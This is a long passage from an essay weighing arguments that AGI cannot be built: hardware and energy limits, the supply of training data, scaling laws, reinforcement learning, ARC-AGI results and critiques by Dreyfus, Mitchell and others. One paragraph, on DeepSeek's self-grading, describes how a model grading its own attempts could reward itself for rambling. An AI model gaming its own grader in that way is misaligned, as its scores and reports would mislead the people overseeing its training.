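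The same limit makes Dettmers's estimate for the brain look high. A brain that performed 10²¹ operations per second on 20 watts would use 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each, only about seven times Landauer's minimum at body temperature. That is about a quarter of the energy released by one molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells use, which seems implausibly little for a useful calculation. A computer might still need 10²¹ FLOP per second to simulate the brain's chemistry, because simulating a physical process, such as a splash of water, can take a lot of arithmetic even when the process itself involves none.

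Dettmers makes a different physical argument, based on biology. He says human brains have reached their maximum size because a pregnant woman couldn't take in enough energy to feed a larger one, and that digital computers are close to a similar limit. In an online comment under the name tim_dettmers, he also argued that nobody could build a silicon computer as dense as the brain, because it would overheat. But an AI system isn't limited by the size of a skull or the energy a body can get from food. The largest data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, as much power as 50 million brains. Spreading chips over a large site slows communication between them, but engineers already train models that way.

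The limits that companies face now are more ordinary:

- *Power.* Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.
- *Chips.* Factories can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, identify this as the bottleneck in chip production. They still expect two years of new hardware to be enough for tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's best models.
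- *Money.* In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that spend more than they earn have to borrow or raise money from investors.

Dettmers was wrong about chips, but he was right that growth in training requires exponentially rising spending, and this is the strongest part of his argument. If the computing power used in training runs grows fivefold a year and computing power per dollar grows only 1.49-fold, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so most of the growth in training comes from spending rather than better chips. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years and more than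 the world's annual output within ten.

### The forecast after one year

Dettmers published his essay on 10 December 2025, so his shorter deadline of one year has almost passed, and there is no sign that scaling has stopped. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

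AI systems have also kept improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, and its top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend.

The index has risen in a straight line while training computation has grown exponentially, which is the pattern Dettmers described. But steady progress that requires ever more computation can still reach AGI if AGI is close enough. Dettmers never says how far away it is, and we can't work that out from the trend, just as we can't find the ceiling of Floridi's S-curve from its early part. The rate of progress can also change. Models improved by only 6 points a year without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, so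 this new method more than doubled the pace.

His longer deadline falls at the end of 2027. The table lists what might count for and against him by then. The thresholds are judgement calls, but they are specific enough to check.

| Measure | Latest trend | Would support Dettmers | Would count against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | up 49% a year | Rubin chips are no better value than the GB300 | Growth of a third or more a year |
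| Capacity for running agents | up 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for arithmetic | It grows no faster than arithmetic | It keeps growing faster than arithmetic |
| Largest training run | up fivefold a year | No run exceeds 10²⁸ FLOP | A run exceeds 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Capabilities index | 174, up 14 points a year | Top score below 180 | Top score of 190 or more |

The planned data centres suggest that scaling will probably slow somewhat but is far from ending. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times that of Colossus 2. If nothing larger opens first, the capacity of the largest data centre will have taken about eleven months to double, rather than seven.

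The rows of the table could also give conflicting results. If chips stop improving but the index keeps rising because of better methods, Dettmers will have been right about hardware but wrong that hardware limits hold AI back. If the index stalls while chips keep improving and training runs keep growing, something other than computing power must be in short supply, most likely data. If training runs stop growing because investors lose patience, he will have been right about the timing, but a later fall in prices could start the growth again. None of these outcomes would establish his claim that AGI will *never* happen.

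## Whether data are a practical limit

A developer with enough chips can still run short of training data. Sceptics make three arguments about data. The first is that people haven't written enough text. The second is that each further gain takes several times as much data as the last, so progress will become too expensive. The third is that current systems learn so little from each example that no amount of data will prepare them for rare or new situations.

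### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They count only text good enough to train on, and they allow for models being usefully trained on the same text more than once. If trends continue, the largest training sets will match the stock between 2026 and 2032.

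Their earlier forecast was wrong. In 2022 they estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers would use them up by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same text several times with little loss of performance. The amount of usable text therefore depends partly on technique, so any forecast of a particular year is uncertain.

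The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, the best recent public figure. That is 11% of the central estimate and a third of the lowest one. The leading American companies rarely publish such numbers, but the computation they use allows a rough estimate. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a run on *D* tokens takes about 0.3 × *D*² FLOP. If the largest runs are now near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the trend in the previous section suggests, they have enough computation for about 130 trillion tokens. If computation grows fivefold a year, they would have enough for the central estimate of 300 trillion around the end of 2027.

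This calculation could be wrong in either direction. It assumes all the computation goes into reading text, but developers now use some of it to let models practise. On the other hand, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-token rule minimises only the cost of training. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so companies often exceed the rule. Meta exceeded it about tenfold with Llama 3 70B. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that exceeding it fivefold would use up the stock of text by 2027.

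OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk as saying that developers have exhausted all human data for AI training, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the world has reached "peak data". DeepSeek's figure suggests that these claims were premature. OpenMined objects that developers have relied mostly on the public web, which leaves out a great deal of private material. Some of this material is becoming available. For example, Silicon Canals reports that Dutch publishers supplied news text to a project called GPT-NL. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone will use private messages on a large scale, because doing so raises legal problems and rival companies hold the messages.

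After running out of new text, developers could still make progress by training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computation before the gains level off. They think progress after 2030 will need new techniques, which they expect researchers to find. The limited supply of text is therefore a good argument against reaching AGI only by training on more of the web, but a much weaker argument against reaching it at all.

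### How much more data each gain takes

Even with unlimited text, the gains from reading more of it shrink. The best-known measurement comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, now called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built with it:

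L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model with loss *L* typically gives the right token a probability of about e^(−L), so a lower loss is better. The other parts are as follows:

- *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.
- *A* / *N*^α is the penalty for having only *N* parameters.
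- *B* / *D*^β is the penalty for having read only *D* tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues published a value of 0.28 for β. At that value, a developer has to multiply *D* by 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, to halve the data penalty. Two halvings need about 140 times the original data, and three need about 1,700 times.

These figures have mostly been superseded. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the formula didn't fit them well. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β too much, and the software that fitted the formula had stopped too early. The corrected exponent is about 0.366, so halving the penalty takes 6.7 times the data instead of 12. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues had already obtained an exponent of 0.353 from different web text, which gives a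 factor of about seven.

The table shows the size of the data penalty under both versions, using the unrounded 2022 exponent of 0.2849.

| Tokens read | Example | Penalty, 2022 version | Penalty, 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | Chinchilla | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| 33 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.058 | 0.024 |
| 300 trillion | The estimated stock | 0.031 | 0.011 |

In the corrected version, going from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens to the entire stock lowers the loss by only 0.013, compared with a perfect predictor's loss of about 1.82. But the loss is an average per token, so over a passage of 1,000 tokens the difference adds up to making the right text about half a million times as probable. Nobody can tell from the formula whether such a gain would teach a model to run a business or only improve its punctuation.

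The formula is also unreliable at this scale. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models trained on at most 500 billion tokens, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that its predictions get worse the further it is extended to larger training runs. The Chinchilla formula also makes the penalty for limited data the same for every model size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same small collections of text and found that the shortage hurt larger models more. Villalobos and colleagues used the formula to estimate the gains from growing models on a fixed stock of text, so their hundredfold figure may be too optimistic.

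Averages also hide how models perform on rare subjects. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models that connect pictures with words. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", appeared in the training data, and compared the counts with the models' performance on each concept. Performance rose in a straight line as the number of examples grew exponentially. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a fish adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points take 10,000 pictures in total, and the ten after that take 100,000.

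The pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so near-copies don't explain it. Since most concepts are rare on the web, the models learned most of them badly. This is good evidence about how such models learned to recognise things, but weaker evidence about AGI, because the study tested image recognition, retrieval and generation rather than reasoning, and because an AI system with a search tool can look up an unfamiliar fish, as a person can.

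These curves also describe particular learning methods. By the Occam bound, explained earlier, the number of examples needed to identify a good program need only grow in proportion to the program's length, so a better method could in principle need far fewer. In a modest example, Xu and colleagues hid random words in the text and trained the model to predict the next word from both the damaged and original versions. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, though the models were small and the method used more computation.

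### What a child learns from

Children are the best evidence that better learning methods exist. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), a child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) puts the total by age 12 at roughly 100 million. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words, which is more than 250,000 times the 12-year-old's total. A child hearing 30,000 words a day, the rate assumed in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), would need 2.4 million years to hear that many.

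Some of that gap exists because language models learn about more subjects than children do. A twelve-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows very little law or organic chemistry, whereas a language model can discuss both in dozens of languages. But training a model on only as much language as a child encounters does not give it a child's knowledge. In the BabyLM challenge, which *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes, researchers compete to build the best model from fewer than 10 million or 100 million words. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard. Models trained on these transcripts improved acceptably at grammar as the data grew, but they improved more slowly at meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text.

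The usual reply is that a child has two other sources of information, evolution and the senses.

Evolution clearly matters, though it can't have stored much specific knowledge. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the space that a trillion-parameter model takes up at 16 bits per parameter, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution must therefore supply something fairly compact, such as a good way of learning and a few useful expectations about people and objects. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) adds that people have evolved to speak but not to read, since writing is only about 5,000 years old. They haven't evolved to do algebra, contract law or programming either. People learn all of these quickly, so evolution must have given them something general.

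Sensory data are harder to compare because the result depends on how they are measured. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 190 million seconds by age 12. At the 30 tokens per second that Villalobos and colleagues use for video, that is less than six billion tokens, still thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek used. Measured in bytes, though, the child has received more data than the model, because each eye sends the brain roughly a megabyte a second, or about 380 terabytes from both eyes over the same period, while 33 trillion tokens of text take up only about 130 terabytes.

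The second count probably overstates the child's input, because what a child sees in a kitchen changes little from one second to the next. People who are blind from birth also learn to speak, reason and do mathematics, so large amounts of visual data can't be essential to general intelligence. Touch, hearing and the freedom to ask questions and try things out may matter more than the number of bits.

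Children also seem to learn differently. In the 2026 comparison of word learning, children learned words faster as they heard more, while language models did not speed up, even when trained on speech addressed to children. That suggests children get better at learning, and researchers may be able to copy some of how they do it. The fleeting-memory experiments are a small example. Making a model's memory of earlier words fade, as a person's does, improved what it learned from a child-sized amount of text.

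So current training uses data much less efficiently than people do, and sensory input explains only part of the difference. Whether this prevents AGI depends on whether developers can get the extra examples some other way.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Developers increasingly create training data instead of collecting them. For mathematics and programming, the main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. It runs roughly like this:

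1. The training software gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. The model writes many different attempts, perhaps 16.
3. The checker marks each one. It may run the code against tests, compare a final number with the known answer, or verify every step of a formal proof.
4. The software adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.
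5. It repeats this with thousands of other problems, adding harder ones as the model improves.

People don't have to write out the solutions. The new information comes from the checker, so a model can in principle find methods that are not in its training text, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

The method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of including a success. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance is less than 1 in 60,000, and nearly all the practice is wasted. Training on human text first makes successes frequent enough for the model to learn from practice. A pass or fail also carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, whereas text gives the model something to learn from at every token. Practice is therefore a slow way for a model to learn facts, but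 it works well for teaching the model to use what it has learned from text.

Zhao (2026) uses these differences in *Why Code, Why Now* to explain why AI became good at programming before most other work. Zhao argues that the structure of the information a task provides limits progress more than model size does, and sorts tasks by the feedback they give a learner.

| Feedback | What the learner finds out | Zhao's examples | Effect of more data and computation |
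|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing separates right from wrong | The general halting problem | No help |
| Adversarial | The target moves in response to the learner | Gaming a ranking algorithm | Unstable progress |
| Noisy | Each example is an unreliable clue | Spam detection | Progress depends on the data |
| Indirect | Mistakes come to light eventually, but nothing confirms success | Testing a program | Progress without certainty |
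| Direct | A checker settles every answer at once | Compiling code, checking a formal proof | Predictable progress |

Programming gives unusually good feedback. A compiler rejects a badly formed program immediately and often points to the faulty line. Programs are also built from parts that work the same way in different places, so what a model learns from one project carries over to others. There is even more text in natural language than in code, and Zhao takes this as evidence that the quantity of data can't be the whole explanation.

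AI systems have now proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, so Zhao's remark that systems based on statistical prediction cannot prove mathematical theorems is out of date. But the rest of the paper puts formal proof in the category with direct feedback and correctly predicts that scaling should bring reliable progress there.

Most human work has no such checker. Nobody can run a test suite on a school curriculum or a plan for entering the Brazilian market. The results may take years to arrive and may depend mostly on luck. A company also learns from one product launch at a time, far fewer than the thousands of attempts a proof checker can mark in an afternoon.

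DeepSeek's answer is to write a list of criteria for each kind of task and have a model grade attempts against it. The same model produces the attempts and grades them, and it is trained to do both. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human judgements and gives robust scores. Zhao's analysis suggests this is risky because a learner that grades its own work has the same blind spots in both roles. If it wrongly rates long answers as better, it will reward itself for rambling. Zhao recommends keeping the grader separate from the learner wherever possible.

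It isn't yet clear how far skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other problems. Some transfer is likely, because planning, noticing contradictions and correcting mistakes are useful in law as well as in algebra. But a lawyer also needs to know what a particular judge dislikes, and a model can't learn that from a proof checker.

### When models learn from other models

Developers also use models to write ordinary training text, such as explanations, dialogues and new versions of existing documents. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe in which all the training text is synthetic. Errors could build up, however, if a model's writing is slightly worse than its sources and the next model learns from that writing.

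Researchers call this *model collapse*. According to Silicon Canals, a 2024 paper in *Nature* found that it happens when each generation of models learns indiscriminately from the output of the last, and that rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 documents, each with that same chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. If the next model learns only from those documents, it can't learn the fact or pass it on. A fact that survives one round has a similar chance of being lost in the next, so over many rounds unusual dialects, minority opinions and odd exceptions disappear.

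Keeping the original human text prevents this. Another study, also described by Silicon Canals, found that models did not collapse when researchers added synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. In the example, the fact stays in the original documents, so every new model can still learn it.

Tying synthetic text to human sources also helps. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a generator to produce text that is faithful to a source document and informative for the model that will train on it. This allowed the model to keep improving from a fixed collection of human writing. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse.

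Checking answers removes errors but doesn't guarantee variety, since a checker will accept the same correct proof idea 10,000 times. Developers have to look for variety separately. With these precautions, degradation looks like a manageable engineering problem rather than a barrier. The remaining limit, described earlier, is that synthetic text can rearrange and extend what people have recorded but can't supply observations that nobody has made.

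### Rare cases on the road

Self-driving cars show the practical effect of rare cases, because companies have put them on public roads and counted the crashes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It also reports that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

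A person who drives 13,500 miles a year for 60 years covers about 810,000 miles. Waymo's fleet had driven 270 million miles, as far as about 330 people drive in their lives, yet some of its cars misread a scene that most new drivers would understand. A learner who has never seen police hold back traffic still knows what police are and why they might block a road. We would expect this gap if the argument from data efficiency is right. If an odd situation comes up once in ten million miles, 270 million miles contain only about 27 examples of it, and there are a great many such situations.

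But the same cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone avoids many common accidents, and this can outweigh worse judgement in strange situations. The two findings measure different things, since an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car handles any one rare event.

Sceptics object that safety is only part of driving well, since a parked car is safe too. They add that Waymo drives only in areas it has chosen and relies on human support staff. These are fair objections to the claim that Waymo's cars can drive anywhere a person can. They are less convincing as evidence that the approach has failed, because the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets after the freeway pause.

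The case also shows how machines can make up for learning slowly. Engineers can use one car's mistake to update every car, and they can simulate thousands of variations of the closure. Neither method helps with a situation that nobody has met or imagined. In such a situation, a car needs general knowledge of the world or the ability to recognize when to stop and ask for help, and several cars on the freeway showed neither.

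Driving is a bounded task in which stopping is often an acceptable response. An AGI would have to handle the full range of cognitive work, and in medicine, research or management, people often need an expert most in unusual cases. High average performance would therefore be weaker evidence of AGI than of safe driving.

### Does AGI need to learn as efficiently as people do?

One argument from October 2025 turned these difficulties into a forecast that AGI has less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2032. Its main steps are:

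1. An AGI must learn from a few examples and deal with novelty about as well as people do.
2. Language models need vastly more examples and often fail at things unlike their training data.
3. Scaling won't fix this, because text may run out around 2028, gains are shrinking, and there is nothing like the web to learn from when it comes to carrying out tasks on a computer.
4. So AGI needs a new kind of AI, and nobody is likely to take one from the first papers to a finished AGI in seven years.

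One critic replied that the first step sets too high a standard. A machine that learns less efficiently than a person could still automate the work if it is far faster and cheaper, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. This reply holds for many jobs, but not for those where the examples the machine lacks don't exist.

A stronger reply separates two kinds of learning. The first is training, which produces the model. A developer can do this inefficiently because it happens once and millions of users share the result. The second happens after training, when the model has to learn a new job from instructions and a few examples. AGI, as defined here, needs to be good at the second kind, but the definition doesn't require training to be efficient, and the evolution that gave humans their ability to learn wasn't efficient either.

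The evidence on learning after training has changed a lot in a year. The sceptic objected that people could solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, while the best AI systems solved fewer than 30%. GPT-6 Astra's results on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, have since weakened that objection. The sceptic also said that a model would have a novel idea if it read the mathematical literature and came up with new proofs. By that standard, AI systems have now had several novel ideas. Practice has also produced some of the missing examples of computer work, but Astra's lower scores on tests of such work show that these skills are still unreliable.

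The fourth step was always the weakest. Another critic noted that large language models were the subject of only a few papers in 2018 and were among the most capable systems in the world seven years later. The sceptic answered that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was invented in 1970 and took about 41 years to achieve its breakthrough in image recognition. Both examples are real, and they differ so much that nobody can justify a probability as low as 0.1%.

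The part of the argument that still stands is about memory. A new employee learns from a few corrections in the first week and still remembers them a year later. A language model can use a correction only while it stays in the text the model is working from, because its parameters don't change. The model can keep notes, but they are a clumsy substitute for experience. Unless developers find a way for models to keep building on what they learn at work, the shortage of data will reappear in every new job, because each job has details that nobody has written down.

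## Whether success at particular tasks leads to general understanding

Many people infer that AI systems are approaching general intelligence because they handle more kinds of task every year. This assumes that whatever lets a machine do the tasks it has mastered will also help it with the rest. Chess is the standard counterexample. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recalls that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Engineers instead reduced chess to a search through possible moves, and Deep Blue beat the world champion though it could do nothing else.

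Floridi rejects the premise when he says that machines act successfully without intelligence, and van Rooij and colleagues reject it when they call AI systems decoys. Other critics reject it for other reasons, and some have made claims that could be tested on later systems.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017. He accused the field of the *first-step fallacy*, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat limited early success as a sign that the whole project will succeed. Dreyfus wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance that one will reach the sky by continuing. In a better-known comparison, claiming progress towards AI is like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards flight to the moon.

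Dreyfus's comparison of AI progress to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon assumes what he needed to show. A monkey at the top of a 40-metre tree has covered about a ten-millionth of the distance, and we know the climb is hopeless because we know how far away the moon is and why no tree will ever reach it. Nobody knows how far AI is from general intelligence or what would stop it from getting there. People eventually reached the moon by another method, so at most the comparison suggests that AGI will need a new one.

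The fallacy is a real error of logic, and no observation could count against that point. But Dreyfus also made a testable claim about an obstacle to general understanding. He thought people know which facts matter in a situation because they have bodies, skills and concerns, and that a program working from stored facts and rules would never manage it. One test of common sense asks the reader to work out who "they" are in pairs of sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" instead of "feared". Hector Levesque and two colleagues designed the original version in 2011 to require common sense, and by Roitblat's count ten models have scored above 85% on a larger successor.

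Roitblat answers that a model might pass the test by association, if "feared" tends to occur near "councilmen". He could be right about this test. But if a critic says after every success that the task never needed common sense, the critic is no longer making a claim about what machines can do.

The number and variety of successes also matter. Deep Blue's victory had a narrow explanation, and any single success might have one. But when one model translates, writes software, explains jokes and proves theorems, a sceptic needs a separate narrow explanation for each, so a shared ability becomes more likely.

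### Uneven ability

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute built on Dreyfus in her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", which lists four fallacies. People assume that narrow AI lies on the same scale as general intelligence, only lower down. They expect tasks to be as easy or hard for a machine as they are for a person. They give tests names like "reading comprehension", so a program with a high score seems to comprehend. And they assume that intelligence happens entirely in the brain, with no need for a body.

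The mistake about easy and hard tasks is the best documented. Tenenbaum (2026) reports in *Language Is Not All You Need* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, in December 2025. It scored less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. A year earlier, OpenAI's o1 had matched the top 0.1% of students on the AIME but couldn't play noughts and crosses successfully.

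Mitchell discussed this pattern in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. A person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, so an examiner can test a few skills and infer the rest. An examiner can't do the same with AI systems. Mitchell's example is a word problem in which someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size. Researchers at Apple found that adding such irrelevant details made every model they tested do substantially worse.

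A system can also score well for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a 2018 study of a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which doctors had more often put next to malignant lesions.

Her claim would be hard to defend if a system scored about as well when testers reworded the questions and its results in one area reliably predicted its results in another. Much of her evidence comes from models that are now old, although she says the odd failures have persisted as systems have improved. A case from July 2026 partly supports her. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, yet it did badly on the simple puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the testing software, which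 did not retain the model's reasoning. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and let the model condense long histories, its score tripled. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, it solved all six levels.

So part of the unevenness came from the test conditions. But a person can use their memory in a puzzle game without anyone enabling it, and a system that depends so heavily on those conditions is less general than its best score suggests.

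People's abilities are also uneven compared with a computer's. They can recognise a friend in a crowd but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. However, the definition of AGI takes the human range as its standard, so even a system with a high average performance isn't an AGI if it excels at nine kinds of problem and fails at a tenth that people can handle.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

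François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 for defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks are. He argued that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer with enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task.

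Suppose a program has practised a card game ten million times and wins 90% of its games, while a newcomer wins 60% after an evening. The program has more skill. Then the rules change so that aces count low. The newcomer adjusts within a few hands, but the program keeps losing until it has practised another million times. By Chollet's measure, the newcomer is far more intelligent.

In the ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

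ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's idea because the solver has to learn by acting. It consists of 135 hand-made games that have no instructions or stated goal and require only basic notions such as objects and counting. When the test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100% and the best AI 0.26%. Two months later, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The failures described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* look like a lack of understanding. The models saw that an action had changed something but drew the wrong general rule, or they mistook the game for a different one from their training data. Sometimes they finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

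By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. Faisal's figures for the newest models also depend on the set-up.

| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved between requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who completed the level. The organisers had expected even a system that finished the games to need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more, and the paper says they were wrong. Astra kept notes in a compact notation it had invented, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

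This is strong evidence that a trained model can learn something new from little experience, but there are reasons to discount it slightly. The scoring originally compared systems with the second-best human player, a much harder standard than the median. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers dropped that standard because, in at least one level, a lucky early choice could decide the score. The count of actions also leaves out everything Astra learned before the test. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge and practice, and a language model has far more of both than any person, at least in text.

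Cost is another measure of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. Even if it had covered all 135 games, it would have cost about $139 a game, while the human testers received about $18 for each game they finished. This gap may not last. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours.

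ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and it doesn't claim that Astra qualifies. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize's next test, due in early 2027, will require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no amount of text can teach a machine what words mean. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who talk through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the land and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place.

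The octopus can manage small talk. When the islander describes a new coconut catapult, vague praise is enough of a reply. Then a bear attacks, and the islander, who has only a few sticks, asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't say anything useful. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the bear problem and got useless answers.

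Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender of the octopus argument can offer two replies, both true, but neither leaves an obstacle to AGI. The first is that chatbots have read a great deal of advice about bears, whereas the octopus heard only two people chatting. But then the octopus fails because it heard too little, and more text might be enough. The second is that developers now train models on images, the results of running code and people's ratings as well as on text, so the argument no longer describes the systems that companies build.

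Ilya Sutskever, whom Mitchell quotes, takes the opposite view, that a network which predicts text accurately must learn about the world the text describes. A model is better at continuing "She let go of the glass and it" if it has captured the fact that glasses fall. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language would always fall well short of people, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe". Mitchell sides more with them. She stresses that people have bodies, seek out information and care what happens to them, and she thinks that any models of the world AI systems have are unlike ours.

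Tenenbaum reports that even GPT-2 could predict how the human brain responds to sentences, but such models did much worse when a task combined language with reasoning about causes, objects or other people. Mice find their way around and handle objects without language, using brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Tenenbaum infers that thinking starts with an ability to model the world, and that language then makes it much more powerful. He proposes having a language model translate a problem into a program that represents possible states of the world and their probabilities, and having that program do the reasoning.

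Tenenbaum's argument is about the best route to intelligent machines. He calls the industry's approach a bet worth pursuing for anyone who has a trillion dollars. If he is right that language alone isn't enough, developers can add the missing part, and he thinks small versions of it already work.

### Who solves the problem

Herbert Roitblat argues that much of a language model's success comes from people. He lists 17 things that people contribute to its problem-solving, including the training data, the number of layers, the way of representing words, the choice of problems and the prompt. He lists only one contribution from the model, the adjustment of parameters. He compares the model to a runner who drives almost the whole marathon course and walks the last few feet. He calls the human contribution *anthropogenic debt*, and a general intelligence would have to eliminate it by framing problems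 for itself.

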